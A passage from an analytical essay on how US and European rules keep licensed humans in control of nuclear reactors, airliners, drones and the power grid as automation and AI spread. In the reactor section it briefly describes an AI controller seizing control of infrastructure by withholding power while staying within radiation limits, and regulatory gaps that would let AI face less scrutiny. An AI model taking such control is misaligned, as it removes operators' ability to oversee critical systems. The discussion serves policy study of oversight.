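Supporters also argue that licensed operators make very small reactors too expensive, and a rough calculation supports them. Today's rule for a one-unit plant requires four licensed people per shift. With five crews to cover nights, weekends and training, that makes 20 people. If each costs $150,000 a year, the total is $3 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so its operators add about 38 cents to the cost of each. The mine's reactor would produce about 39,000 megawatt-hours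 a year, so its operators would add $76 to the cost of each, which is more than wholesale electricity usually sells for. Under this rule, a plant of that size would probably never get built.

The NRC estimates that Part 57 as a whole would save industry and the agency much more, between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion depending on the discount rate. Little of that seems to come from the operator rules. At a public meeting in May 2026, described in NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), a participant asked how the agency had calculated that 90 per cent of the savings come from quality assurance requirements.

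### Where the case is weak

The NRC justifies generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) by pointing to passive features, but the test in Part 57 is looser than that reasoning. A plant would be operator-independent if its design needs no operator action, so a reactor that depended on a pump started automatically by software could apparently qualify too. Safety in such a plant would depend on automation instead of an operator, and the argument from passive features would not apply.

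One participant in the May meeting cited a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who review the NRC's safety work, which raised several issues with the proposal, including that it is too broad. Another asked whether the dose limit would apply to each reactor separately or to all the reactors in a connected power system. If one fault or attacker affected all of them, ten reactors that each stayed just under 1 rem might together expose a neighbour to nearly 10 rem.

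If the NRC makes a mistake in reviewing a plant, operators examined under Part 55 might still catch the consequences. A plant with GLROs relies more heavily on the review, because the review established that its operators' actions don't matter to safety. FedScoop reports that the agency is losing staff faster than normal and that the White House budget for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

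The measure on test data could add to the strain. It lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analysis and results from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense, which might include evidence that a design needs no operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others objected to the measure, and critics argued that some of the data could be classified and that the two departments tolerate different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently and that applicants must meet the same safety standards. Both sides could be right, because the NRC could keep its standards but lose the staff who know how to apply them.

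The NRC's reason for giving GLROs emergency authority raises a further problem. The NRC would let them approve departures from the plant's licence because it cannot predict every situation a plant might meet. That is a good reason, but it means that a GLRO's judgement would matter most when the safety case had turned out to be wrong, and the safety case is the grounds for not having the NRC examine GLROs. A company could partly fix this by training GLROs intensively on failures of the plant's supposedly passive features, but the proposal doesn't obviously require this.

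The test also measures only harm from radiation. A reactor that supplied a hospital or a military base could stay far below 1 rem while its controller kept it from producing any power. Under Part 57 it would still be operator-independent, because the dose limit doesn't cover who controls the power supply. For anyone worried about AI taking control of infrastructure rather than physically damaging it, this is the larger gap.

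### What AI does in reactors now

So far AI has mostly helped plant staff. At Diablo Canyon in California, the utility PG&E has installed a generative AI system from the company Atomic Canyon that searches the plant's technical documents. Argonne National Laboratory has developed software that diagnoses faulty equipment from sensor readings and uses a language model to explain its findings to operators. Neither system moves control rods, and apparently no company has reported letting AI move them at an American power reactor.

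In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services announced joint work on AI tools and detailed computer models of reactors, eventually aiming for autonomous operation. In *Nuclear Microreactor Transient and Load-Following Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Leo Tunkle and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Idaho National Laboratory tested AI on the task that Part 53 has just made legal. They trained a controller by trial and error to turn the drums that regulate a microreactor's power. On short changes in demand, it tracked the target more closely than a conventional controller. Over 300 minutes the conventional controller was more accurate, but the learned one stayed within 1 per cent despite having trained only on short runs. The tests used a simplified mathematical model of a reactor, so they show little about how the controller would handle sensor faults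 or worn machinery.

A reactor doesn't need AI to run by itself. Westinghouse plans autonomous operation for its eVinci microreactor on a control platform that uses fixed logic, which engineers can inspect and test line by line. It is much easier for a regulator to approve than a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 does allow for the possibility of AI control, with a scale that ends in machines making decisions without human intervention, but including that level in the scale does not amount to approving it.

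A company that wanted an AI to control a reactor could seek NRC approval in two ways. It could put the AI in the protection system and try to prove that it always acts correctly, which looks nearly hopeless at present. Or it could put the AI in the ordinary control system and argue that doses would stay within 1 rem whatever the AI did. A company with an operator-independent plant has already made most of the second argument in order to use GLROs, so the NRC would have less reason to closely examine either the AI or the operators.

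## How much of flying must stay with certificated pilots?

An airliner in trouble has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, whereas a reactor can be shut down and cooled in place. For passenger airlines and operators of large freighters, Section 121.385 of Title 14 of the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations sets a minimum crew of two pilots. The operator must name one of them pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. Section 121.543 requires both pilots to stay at their stations during cruise as well as takeoff and landing. Either may leave briefly to perform a duty or use the toilet, but may leave to rest only if a relief pilot takes over.

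These are staffing rules, so neither requires the pilots to do the work by hand.

The minimum number of pilots is lower for small aircraft. Under Part 135, which covers charter and commuter flights, a company normally needs a second pilot to carry passengers in cloud. With an approved autopilot and the FAA's permission, it can carry up to nine passengers with one pilot. American law therefore already lets an autopilot replace a licensed second pilot when few lives are at stake.

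### Getting and keeping the certificate

American pilots earn certificates in stages. A private certificate takes at least 40 hours of flying, and a commercial one, which lets the holder fly for pay, usually takes 250. Both pilots of an airliner need an airline transport pilot certificate. To get the standard version, a pilot must be at least 23, have 1,500 hours of flying, pass a written test and a flight test, and complete a course that includes 10 hours in simulators.

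Congress imposed the 1,500-hour standard on first officers in 2010, a year after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo. Both pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed, which is one reason critics doubt that the number measures skill. The FAA lets some first officers aged 21 or over qualify with fewer hours. Military pilots need 750, graduates of approved four-year aviation degrees need 1,000, and graduates of two-year ones need 1,250. To become a captain, a pilot needs the full certificate and, in most cases, another 1,000 hours of airline flying.

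A pilot earns the type rating for a particular jet by training and passing a test on that model. Simulators now match the real aircraft so closely that a pilot's first flight in it often has passengers aboard, with a training captain in the other seat.

A captain must pass a medical examination every year, and every six months from the age of 40. Under the standard rules, captains must also complete a simulator check or training session every six months and first officers every year, though many airlines follow FAA-approved programmes with a different timetable. Pilots must make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, which they can do in a simulator. Since 2019 airlines have also had to give them simulator practice in flying by hand at low speed, flying by hand with false airspeed readings, and recovering from stalls.

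Unlike a reactor operator's licence, a pilot's certificate has no expiry date and stays valid if the pilot loses a job. A captain who defies an employer can therefore still fly for another one. The move would mean lower pay and a worse schedule, though, because both depend on seniority at American airlines, and a pilot who changes airline starts again at the bottom.

### The captain's authority

Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands, and must send a written report only if the FAA asks for one. A senior reactor operator has the narrower power to approve a company's proposed departure from its licence.

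Captains can also refuse to take off. An airline flight needs the agreement of both the captain and a dispatcher, a certificated person at the airline's operations centre who shares responsibility for planning the flight. A manager who wants an unsafe flight to depart has to persuade two people, each of whom could lose a certificate for agreeing.

Captains may not always feel free to use this authority. The Straits Times' *Airline pilots must be given final say on flying in war zones* describes what the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, a global group of pilots' unions, demanded in April 2026 during the Iran war. The federation wanted a captain's refusal to fly over a conflict zone to be final, with no penalty or commercial pressure. This suggests that some pilots don't have that freedom now.

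According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 69.1 per cent of 7,200 pilots worried about the consequences of refusing to extend a duty period, and 24.2 per cent flew when unfit or too tired without reporting it. A pilots' association commissioned the survey, and exhausted pilots had more reason to answer it, so the true shares may well be lower. Even if the true shares were half as large, many pilots would still be hesitating to use an authority they formally have.

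### A flight from gate to gate

At the gate in Denver, the pilots of an Airbus A320 bound for Boston load the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds into the flight management computer, which predicts the fuel use and arrival time. Other software calculates the takeoff speeds. One pilot enters the figures and the other checks them, because a wrong weight produces wrong speeds and the computer may be unable to detect the mistake.

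Automatic taxiing and takeoff are still under research, according to *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), part of a European study of smaller crews. The captain taxis by hand. On the runway, the pilot who is flying sets the thrust levers and steers with the pedals, while the engine computers hold the chosen power. The captain can decide to stop up to a calculated speed. Beyond it there isn't enough runway left to stop, so the takeoff continues even if an engine fails. The pilot then pulls back on a sidestick to lift the nose.

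Soon after takeoff the pilots switch on the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces and follows the stored route while another system adjusts the engines. From then on, the pilots mostly give the aircraft instructions. When a controller clears the flight to 33,000 feet, one pilot sets that altitude with a knob and the other confirms it. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet apart vertically, FAA rules require equipment that holds altitude automatically. The rules therefore call for automatic altitude control, monitored by a licensed pilot, for most of this flight.

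During cruise, the pilots check the remaining fuel against the flight plan, look for storms on the radar, negotiate detours and keep track of airports where they could land. If another aircraft comes too close, a warning system issues an instruction to climb or descend. On most airliners a pilot flies that manoeuvre by hand within seconds, though on some newer ones the autopilot does it.

The computer calculates where the descent should begin, but the aircraft stays level until a pilot selects a lower altitude. The pilots lower the flaps and wheels. In good weather, one of them usually turns off the autopilot during the last few minutes and lands by hand. In thick fog, the pilots generally have to let the autopilot land, because they can't see enough to do it themselves. An automatic landing requires a suitably equipped runway and aircraft and a specially trained crew, who must abandon the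 landing if something looks wrong.

Pilots often fly by hand for less than ten minutes in total on such a trip. Their other work is harder to time. They accept or refuse clearances, notice when the weather requires a new plan, and catch each other's mistakes.

### Limits on what pilots can command

The A320's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In normal conditions, the computers keep the aircraft within fixed limits however far the pilot moves the stick, a function called flight-envelope protection. They cap the bank at 67 degrees and the load on the airframe at 2.5 times the force of gravity, and they keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall.

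Boeing's 777 and 787 also use computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but the pilot can override most of the computers' limits. The control wheel resists beyond 35 degrees of bank, and a pilot who turns it harder gets more bank. The pilot can also disconnect the main flight computers with a switch. The older 737 design uses cables and hydraulics, and its control column shakes to warn of a stall.

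Boeing and Airbus also differ in how much pilots can feel through the controls. On most Boeing airliners the two pilots' columns move together, and the throttles move when the automation changes the power. On an Airbus A320 each sidestick moves separately and the thrust levers stay still, so pilots have to rely on the displays for information that Boeing pilots can also feel. Boeing's arrangement seems better at giving pilots the independent information they need for real control.

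A good argument for Airbus's hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb the wing can deliver, with little danger of stalling. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that designers did not foresee. In 1985 the crew of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific pulled out of a dive with a force of about 5 times gravity, which bent the aircraft, and landed it. An A320's computers would have limited the force to half that, though they might also have prevented the dive. Accident records don't obviously favour either company, since current airliners from both crash very rarely.

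The protections depend on sensors. When an A320's computers detect that too many readings disagree, they drop some or all of the limits and give the pilot more direct control. If an aircraft's computers accept false readings, a protective system can work against the crew, as happened on a Qantas Airbus in 2008 and, with a different system, on two Boeing 737 MAXs.

Section 91.3 gives the captain of an A320 the same final authority as the captain of a 787, but the FAA approved the A320 with flight controls that prevent the captain from banking it to 70 degrees. As with the flight engineer, the FAA allowed a machine to take over part of a person's role by approving the aircraft, without changing the rules about pilots.

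### One pilot in the cockpit

On long passenger flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Under FAA rules, two pilots may fly for up to 8 or 9 hours, depending on when they start. Three may fly for up to 13 hours, and four for longer. Manufacturers have proposed a cheaper arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations would put only one pilot aboard.

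A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre studied both ideas for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the results in June 2025 as *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The group began with what two pilots do now in situations ranging from a radio call to a fire, and worked out what would change if one of them were asleep. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. The other used an A350 simulator for normal flying, system failures and a passenger's medical emergency. The period with one pilot flying alone was designed to last 150 minutes, including the time to wake and brief the other pilot.

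In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the period when one pilot flew alone while the other rested, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. A colleague in the next seat would notice a pilot slumping or making strange inputs, on average within about 90 seconds according to an older simulation. The researchers found no instrument that could detect these signs as well. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and many freighters carry no attendants.

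A sleeping pilot is a poor backup because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. Most participants found it hard to follow a procedure that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse, because people at 35,000 feet typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeper would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

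The lone pilot would also have nobody to check their decisions. One participant who was dealing with the sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error went uncorrected until the other pilot came back. The researchers also considered toilet breaks, which become a problem when a pilot urgently needs one and the only colleague is still half asleep.

Some results favoured the proposal. Pilots rated their workload while flying alone as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. The second result is weak evidence, though, because few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

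EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits and within the limits of the research. It did not conclude that the idea is unsafe. Manufacturers had told the researchers little about the systems they planned to install, including the one to detect an unconscious pilot, so nobody could judge how well those systems would work. It is reasonable to make the companies produce the evidence, since they want the rule changed.

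The companion report on single-pilot flights compares cases of pilot incapacitation in American accident data for the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all in aircraft flown by one pilot. Rutten and colleagues reason that an airliner with a single pilot would therefore need to be able to fly by itself, including abandoning a takeoff, choosing an airport and landing. The pilot would mostly monitor, and would be there to make decisions in situations nobody had foreseen.

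The second pilot therefore matters more to the licensing question than the job title suggests. An airline could not safely remove that pilot until it had an aircraft that could manage without the first. It would then be paying the remaining pilot to sit through thousands of uneventful flights, and the case for keeping that pilot would rest on rare events whose frequency nobody can estimate well. A two-pilot minimum avoids a dispute over whether the remaining pilot is needed.

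### The case for and against smaller crews

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of one-pilot cruising, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that its new technology would help crews organise their cockpit time better and get more balanced rest. Rutten and colleagues say its design aims include detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, making the aircraft more resilient and preserving the pilot's role. Airbus also has a commercial interest, since an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long routes should be easier to sell. The savings are uncertain, because the European researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

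Unions representing pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) put the opposing case to the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, in August 2025. Their paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, argues that two people can share an understanding of a changing situation, catch each other's errors and respond to a security threat. It adds that new pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight, and that more automation introduces design and programming faults of its own. These are good points, and the simulator results support several of them. But the unions also want to protect their members' jobs, and they go beyond the evidence when they claim that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot, a question EASA left open.

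In the survey of fatigue among European pilots, 76.8 per cent reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. If that figure is even roughly right, it supports both Airbus's argument that pilots need more rest and the unions' argument that leaving one pilot alone at the controls for two hours is risky.

Goytia (2025) reported in January of that year, in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA now plans to concentrate on a "smart cockpit" for aircraft that still carry two pilots, with equipment that reduces their workload and monitors their alertness. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which has tested automatic emergency diversions, to stay at the research stage for some years.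 The FAA appears to have proposed no change to its two-pilot minimum. The unions gave ICAO an information paper, which does not ask for a decision, and ICAO seems not to have made one.

EASA's pause protects two-pilot crews for now, but it also lets manufacturers build a case for smaller ones. EASA wants experience from normal flights before it reconsiders. If a monitoring system correctly detects a drowsy pilot on one of those flights, with a second pilot there in case it fails, the flight will become evidence for removing the second pilot.

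### Drones without certificated pilots

The FAA has been more willing to drop pilot certificates for drones. Today the pilot of a small commercial drone must pass a written test to get a remote pilot certificate, and must normally keep the drone in sight. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's view. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their loads, could deliver parcels, spray crops or survey land at or below 400 feet.

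The proposal describes two jobs, neither of which would require an FAA pilot certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and a flight coordinator would watch the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says that supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and that the company would judge whether they had enough. The Transportation Security Administration could still check both supervisors and coordinators against watchlists and criminal records, so the government would vet them more closely for security risks than for ability.

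DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reason for not requiring a licence, which is that a pilot controls a conventional aircraft from the cockpit, whereas the agency expects these drones to fly largely by themselves. The town with the automated swing bridge could have made the same argument. Part 108 would still require a person to oversee the flights, so it would keep a staffing rule but drop the licence. This goes further than the rules for generally licensed reactor operators, who still hold a licence as a class.

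The case for this is reasonable for a 10-pound drone carrying medicine but weaker near the top of the weight range. The FAA long used 1,320 pounds as the weight limit for most light-sport aeroplanes, and a hobbyist needs a pilot certificate to fly one alone over a field. A company could fly a drone of the same weight over houses, supervised by someone whom only the company had examined. The FAA would apply tighter restrictions over denser populations, and larger operations or those using heavier drones would need an operating certificate, closer FAA oversight and a training programme. The FAA would also consider case by case how many drones could fly at once, a number that matters for the same reason as the number of reactors when one person oversees 20 of them.

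Part 108 would give some of these drones priority over licensed pilots. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to these drones in certain places, though not around airports or over the most crowded areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). FLYING reports that pilots objected to the relaxed training and to favouring the drone industry in this way, and that the FAA received more than a million comments.

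The rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. Ryan reports that White House officials had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the FAA had a legal deadline of 7 December. The FAA had reopened comments in January, but only on how aircraft detect one another and who gives way. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) quotes the Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, saying that what is already public is "very much what's coming", so the certificate requirement is unlikely to return.

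### Automatic landings and uncrewed freighters

Some small aircraft can already land without a pilot's help. The FAA first approved Garmin's emergency autoland system in 2020. A passenger can press a button, or the system can engage by itself when it calculates that the pilot is no longer responding. It chooses an airport, broadcasts radio messages, flies the approach, lands and stops the engine.

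In December 2025 a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and its Garmin emergency landing system engaged automatically. The two pilots aboard put on oxygen masks and, according to their company, chose to let the system finish. It landed the plane safely near Denver. The system had been sold as a rescue for people whose pilot could not fly, but in its first complete use in an emergency, conscious, qualified pilots seem to have judged it the safer choice. The flight still needs a certificated pilot, and the system is approved only for emergencies.

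That is most likely to change first in freight, because a crash would kill fewer people. In November 2023 Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody aboard while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. The Caravan is far too heavy for Part 108, so the company has to seek FAA approval for its own system. It would not have to change the two-pilot rule, because small freighters like the Caravan usually fly under Part 135 with a single pilot. A large uncrewed freight jet would need an exemption from the airline rules or a new set of rules.

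A remote pilot can keep the certificate and still have much less control than a pilot on board. Like a remote reactor operator, he or she depends on a communications link. Rutten and colleagues add that ground staff backing up a single airline pilot might suddenly have to take over a flight after watching several quiet ones for hours. If the link fails, the aircraft has to finish the flight by itself, so designers must again build a machine that can operate without the person.

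### How EASA would grade AI

In its 2024 guidance, EASA instead classifies aviation AI systems by how work and authority are divided between the machine and the human, and uses that classification to decide how much to demand of them.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Suggests a decision or action | Chooses whether to follow it |
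| 2A | Carries out tasks that the human assigns | Directs it and keeps full authority |
| 2B | Decides and acts jointly with the human | Shares authority and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Cannot override it |

Under EASA's guidance, a program that recommended a diversion airport would be level 1B. If it also reprogrammed the route on the captain's order, it would be level 2A. The developer has to prove more about the software as the human's role shrinks, and from level 2 must pay particular attention to how the person and the AI communicate. In November 2025 EASA formally proposed the parts of this guidance that cover levels 1 and 2, leaving level 3 for later.

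EASA's approach has an advantage over Part 108, which treats a smaller human role as a reason to stop testing the human. But EASA grades the role that the designer intends, so the grade stays the same even when a tired pilot accepts every suggestion from a level 1B system and gives it roughly the influence of a level 3 system.

The scale also leaves out automation that does not learn from data. In normal flight, pilots cannot override the 67-degree bank limit set by the A320's computers. That limit would resemble level 3B if a neural network enforced it, but engineers wrote the logic by hand, so ordinary certification rules apply. A manufacturer could take much more authority away from pilots in the same way without coming under the AI rules.

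## What do certified operators control on the power grid?

Nobody commands the whole power grid as a captain commands an aircraft. The mainland United States has three large grids, in the east, the west and Texas, and hundreds of companies own the power stations and lines. Three kinds of organisation direct them from control centres:

- A balancing authority keeps generation equal to demand in its area.
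- A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines, transformers and switches in its area.
- A reliability coordinator oversees a wider region and can give orders to the other two.

One organisation can fill all three roles, as the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does for most of Texas. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the organisation covers 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand, more than 27 million customers and about 1,250 generating units. ERCOT owns none of these units, but its operators direct them by computer and telephone.

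### How an industry standard becomes binding

NERC's chief executive described it in testimony as a not-for-profit regulatory authority that develops and enforces mandatory standards (Robb, 2026). It is not a government agency, but it has legal power in the United States under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, two years after a blackout across the north-east. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the national standard-writer in July 2006.

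Industry committees do most of the drafting of NERC's standards. NERC's board adopts each standard, and FERC either approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a given subject but can't write one itself. Once FERC approves a standard, a company that breaks it can face penalties.

NERC's *PER-003-2*, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, which FERC approved in November 2018, sets the staffing rule for control rooms. It covers the real-time operating positions of reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities. An uncertified person, such as a trainee, may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the work. Failing to staff a position properly is always a severe violation.

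Unlike the NRC's staffing table for large reactors, PER-003 sets no minimum crew size. The company draws up its own list of real-time positions and shows auditors that a certified person filled each one. If software let the company merge five desks into one, it would need a certified operator only at that desk. An older standard, PER-004-2, required reliability coordinators to have certified operators on duty around the clock, but NERC later retired it as redundant.

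The supervision requirement covers only "personnel", so software that took over a trainee's task would not need a certified supervisor, although the operator at the desk would presumably still be responsible for the result.

### The examination and the training

NERC offers four certification exams, which certified operators draft with help from specialists in test design. The certificates qualify their holders to work in different control centres.

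| Certificate | Reliability coordinator | Transmission operator | Balancing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balancing, Interchange and Transmission Operator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission Operator | No | Yes | No |
| Balancing and Interchange Operator | No | No | Yes |

"Interchange" is the planned transfer of power between neighbouring areas. The broadest certificate covers eight subjects, including emergency operations, voltage, and protection and control, so candidates must know something about the automatic equipment around them.

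The examination is a multiple-choice test on a computer with no practical part, and NERC requires no medical. According to NERC, holders must complete continuing education every three years to renew their certificates. The programme has traditionally required between 140 and 200 hours, depending on the certificate, including some simulation. Unlike a reactor operator's licence, the certificate stays valid if its holder moves to another company.

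Operators can't learn a particular network from the examination, so a separate standard, NERC's *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training*, requires their employers to train them systematically. Each company must list the real-time tasks its operators perform, train them for those tasks, and verify "at least once" that each operator can do their assigned tasks. If a task changes, the company has six months to verify the operator again. Companies responsible for the most critical limits, where a breach could set off cascading failures, must also use simulation to train operators for emergencies.

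This is much weaker than the NRC's requirement of an annual operating test. An operator could pass the check on restoring a dead section of the grid at 30 and never have to pass it again, although a conscientious company would practise it regularly.

According to FERC, the joint American and Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout urged NERC to require training for operators, their supervisors and IT staff in recognising and responding to "abnormal automation system activity". PER-005 does not specifically require this training, though a company may include it in its list of tasks.

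Power-station staff who control a generator in real time and take instructions from the grid's control centres come under a different standard, PER-006. They must learn how the protection systems that affect their generator work, but don't need a NERC certificate. According to Dahlgren, a reliability specialist at the power-plant services company NAES, the standard took effect in April 2021 and replaced a vaguer duty to be "familiar" with protection systems.

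### Giving an order

Suppose a line near Waco is carrying too much power. An ERCOT operator phones the control room of the utility that owns the line and tells the operator there to open a particular breaker. The utility's operator repeats the order, and the ERCOT operator either confirms that the repetition is correct or reissues the order. The COM-002 standard requires companies to include this exchange in their procedures because opening the wrong breaker could make the problem worse.

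NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command "by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state of equipment on the high-voltage grid. Two standards, TOP-001 and IRO-001, require the recipient to comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The recipient must report any inability to comply.

A utility's operator can refuse an order to energise a line while a repair crew is working on it, but can't refuse an order just because it seems unwise. An aircraft captain has much more discretion before takeoff. Still, when an order passes from one control room to another, at least two people hear it, and the recipient can question it.

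Under this definition, an AI program that telephoned a power station would not count as operating personnel, so its command would not be an Operating Instruction and these standards would not oblige anyone to obey it. But computers send most of the signals that change a generator's output without any such conversation, and generators follow them under market rules and contracts.

### What acts, and how fast

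Control of the grid has several layers. The times below are typical, and they vary from one region to another.

| Layer | Speed | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | A fraction of a second | Detect faults and open breakers; cut off some customers if frequency falls too far | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
| Governors and fast batteries | Up to several seconds | Raise or lower output as frequency changes | Staff arrange for enough of them to be available |
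| Automatic generation control | New signals every few seconds | Adjusts selected generators to correct the balance | Operators can suspend it or take a generator off it |
| Market dispatch | About every five minutes | Finds the cheapest output for each generator that respects the limits of the lines | Operators can change limits and override results |
| System operators | Minutes to hours | Switch lines, start plants, order customers cut off | Decide and give the order |

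Frequency is the grid's main measure of balance. American generators turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If a large power station fails, the remaining generators suddenly supply more power than they receive from their turbines. The difference comes out of the energy in their spinning shafts, which slow down.

The initial speed of the fall follows from a short formula:

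rate of frequency change = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 2.75 gigawatts (GW) of generation while its spinning machines store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy, enough to supply 1 GW for 150 seconds. The frequency starts to fall at 2.75 × 60 ÷ (2 × 150), or 0.55 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it drops by 0.7 Hz in about 1.3 seconds.

The formula has a factor of 2 because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a machine that slows by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its energy. A drop of 0.7 Hz slows the machines by a little under 1.2 per cent. This releases roughly 2.3 per cent of the stored energy, or 3.5 gigawatt-seconds, which covers a shortfall of 2.75 GW for 1.3 seconds.

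The example is illustrative but plausible. The two reactors at the South Texas Project together produce roughly 2.75 GW, and relays in Texas start cutting off customers at 59.3 Hz, 0.7 Hz below normal.

An operator could not even read an alarm in that time. For the same drop to take a minute, the grid would need about 47 times as much stored energy. Better training or a larger crew would not help, so requiring human approval for these actions would cause blackouts. As with a reactor's protection system, people keep control of later decisions only because a machine acts first.

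### Before and after the first seconds

Much of an operator's influence over those 1.3 seconds comes from decisions made hours earlier. Operators can keep extra generators running to store more energy in spinning machines. They can limit the output of the largest plant so that its failure would remove less power from the grid. They also make sure enough reserve is ready, including batteries and large customers that have agreed to let a relay disconnect them.

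Operators don't make all these decisions freely. ERCOT uses a software model to predict how much spinning energy will be available. ERCOT calculates how much reserve it needs once a year, and acknowledges in its white paper that this can underestimate the need at times. An operator on shift can add to the reserve but starts from a figure that analysts chose months before.

Planners also decide in advance which customers will lose power. Each utility selects the circuits that relays will disconnect at a given frequency, and it has to keep these largely separate from the ones its operators would disconnect by hand. Otherwise, if an operator had already cut off a district to save power, the relay there would have nothing left to disconnect. The emergency-planning standard, EOP-011-4, covers both manual and automatic disconnection. Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in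 Texas, lists October 2024 as the effective date for the manual provisions and April 2027 for the automatic ones.

Once relays and batteries have stopped the fall in frequency, operators take over. They find out what failed, start replacement generation, and check whether any line is overloaded. A NERC standard generally gives a balancing authority 15 minutes to restore its balance after a large loss of generation. Operators must also prepare for another failure, because a grid that has used its reserves may not withstand one. They then reconnect customers in stages.

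This division of work fails if a disturbance spreads faster than people can act. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the final collapse took seconds.

### How far operators can overrule the software

Operators do well on some of the five conditions for real control. They can take a generator off automatic control and direct its output by telephone. They can also lower the permitted flow on a line, which forces the dispatch program to find another solution. They can't stop a relay from acting once it has detected a fault, and they shouldn't be able to.

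Certified operators have an unusual power over the software they use. NERC's standards require control centres to give their system operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and analysis systems. If the IT department wants to take down the alarm program during a storm, the operator on shift can refuse. Control centres could use the same power to block updates to an AI tool at a dangerous moment, at least when the update counts as maintenance.

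Independent information is harder to get. An operator can't see the whole grid directly, and nearly everything he knows about it comes through one energy management system, which collects measurements from substations and estimates the state of the rest of the grid. NERC requires a separate monitor to warn operators if their alarm software stops working. An operator can also telephone a power station or a neighbouring control centre, but he will only do so if he has a reason to doubt what is on the screen.

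According to the white paper, most price anomalies in ERCOT's real-time market came from wrong data fed into its dispatch program, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under ERCOT's existing checks. These were pricing errors, and an error that overloaded a line would set off alarms much sooner. Even so, the program was giving trained people new instructions every five minutes, and they had no easy way to tell that some of its inputs were wrong.

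### AI in the control room

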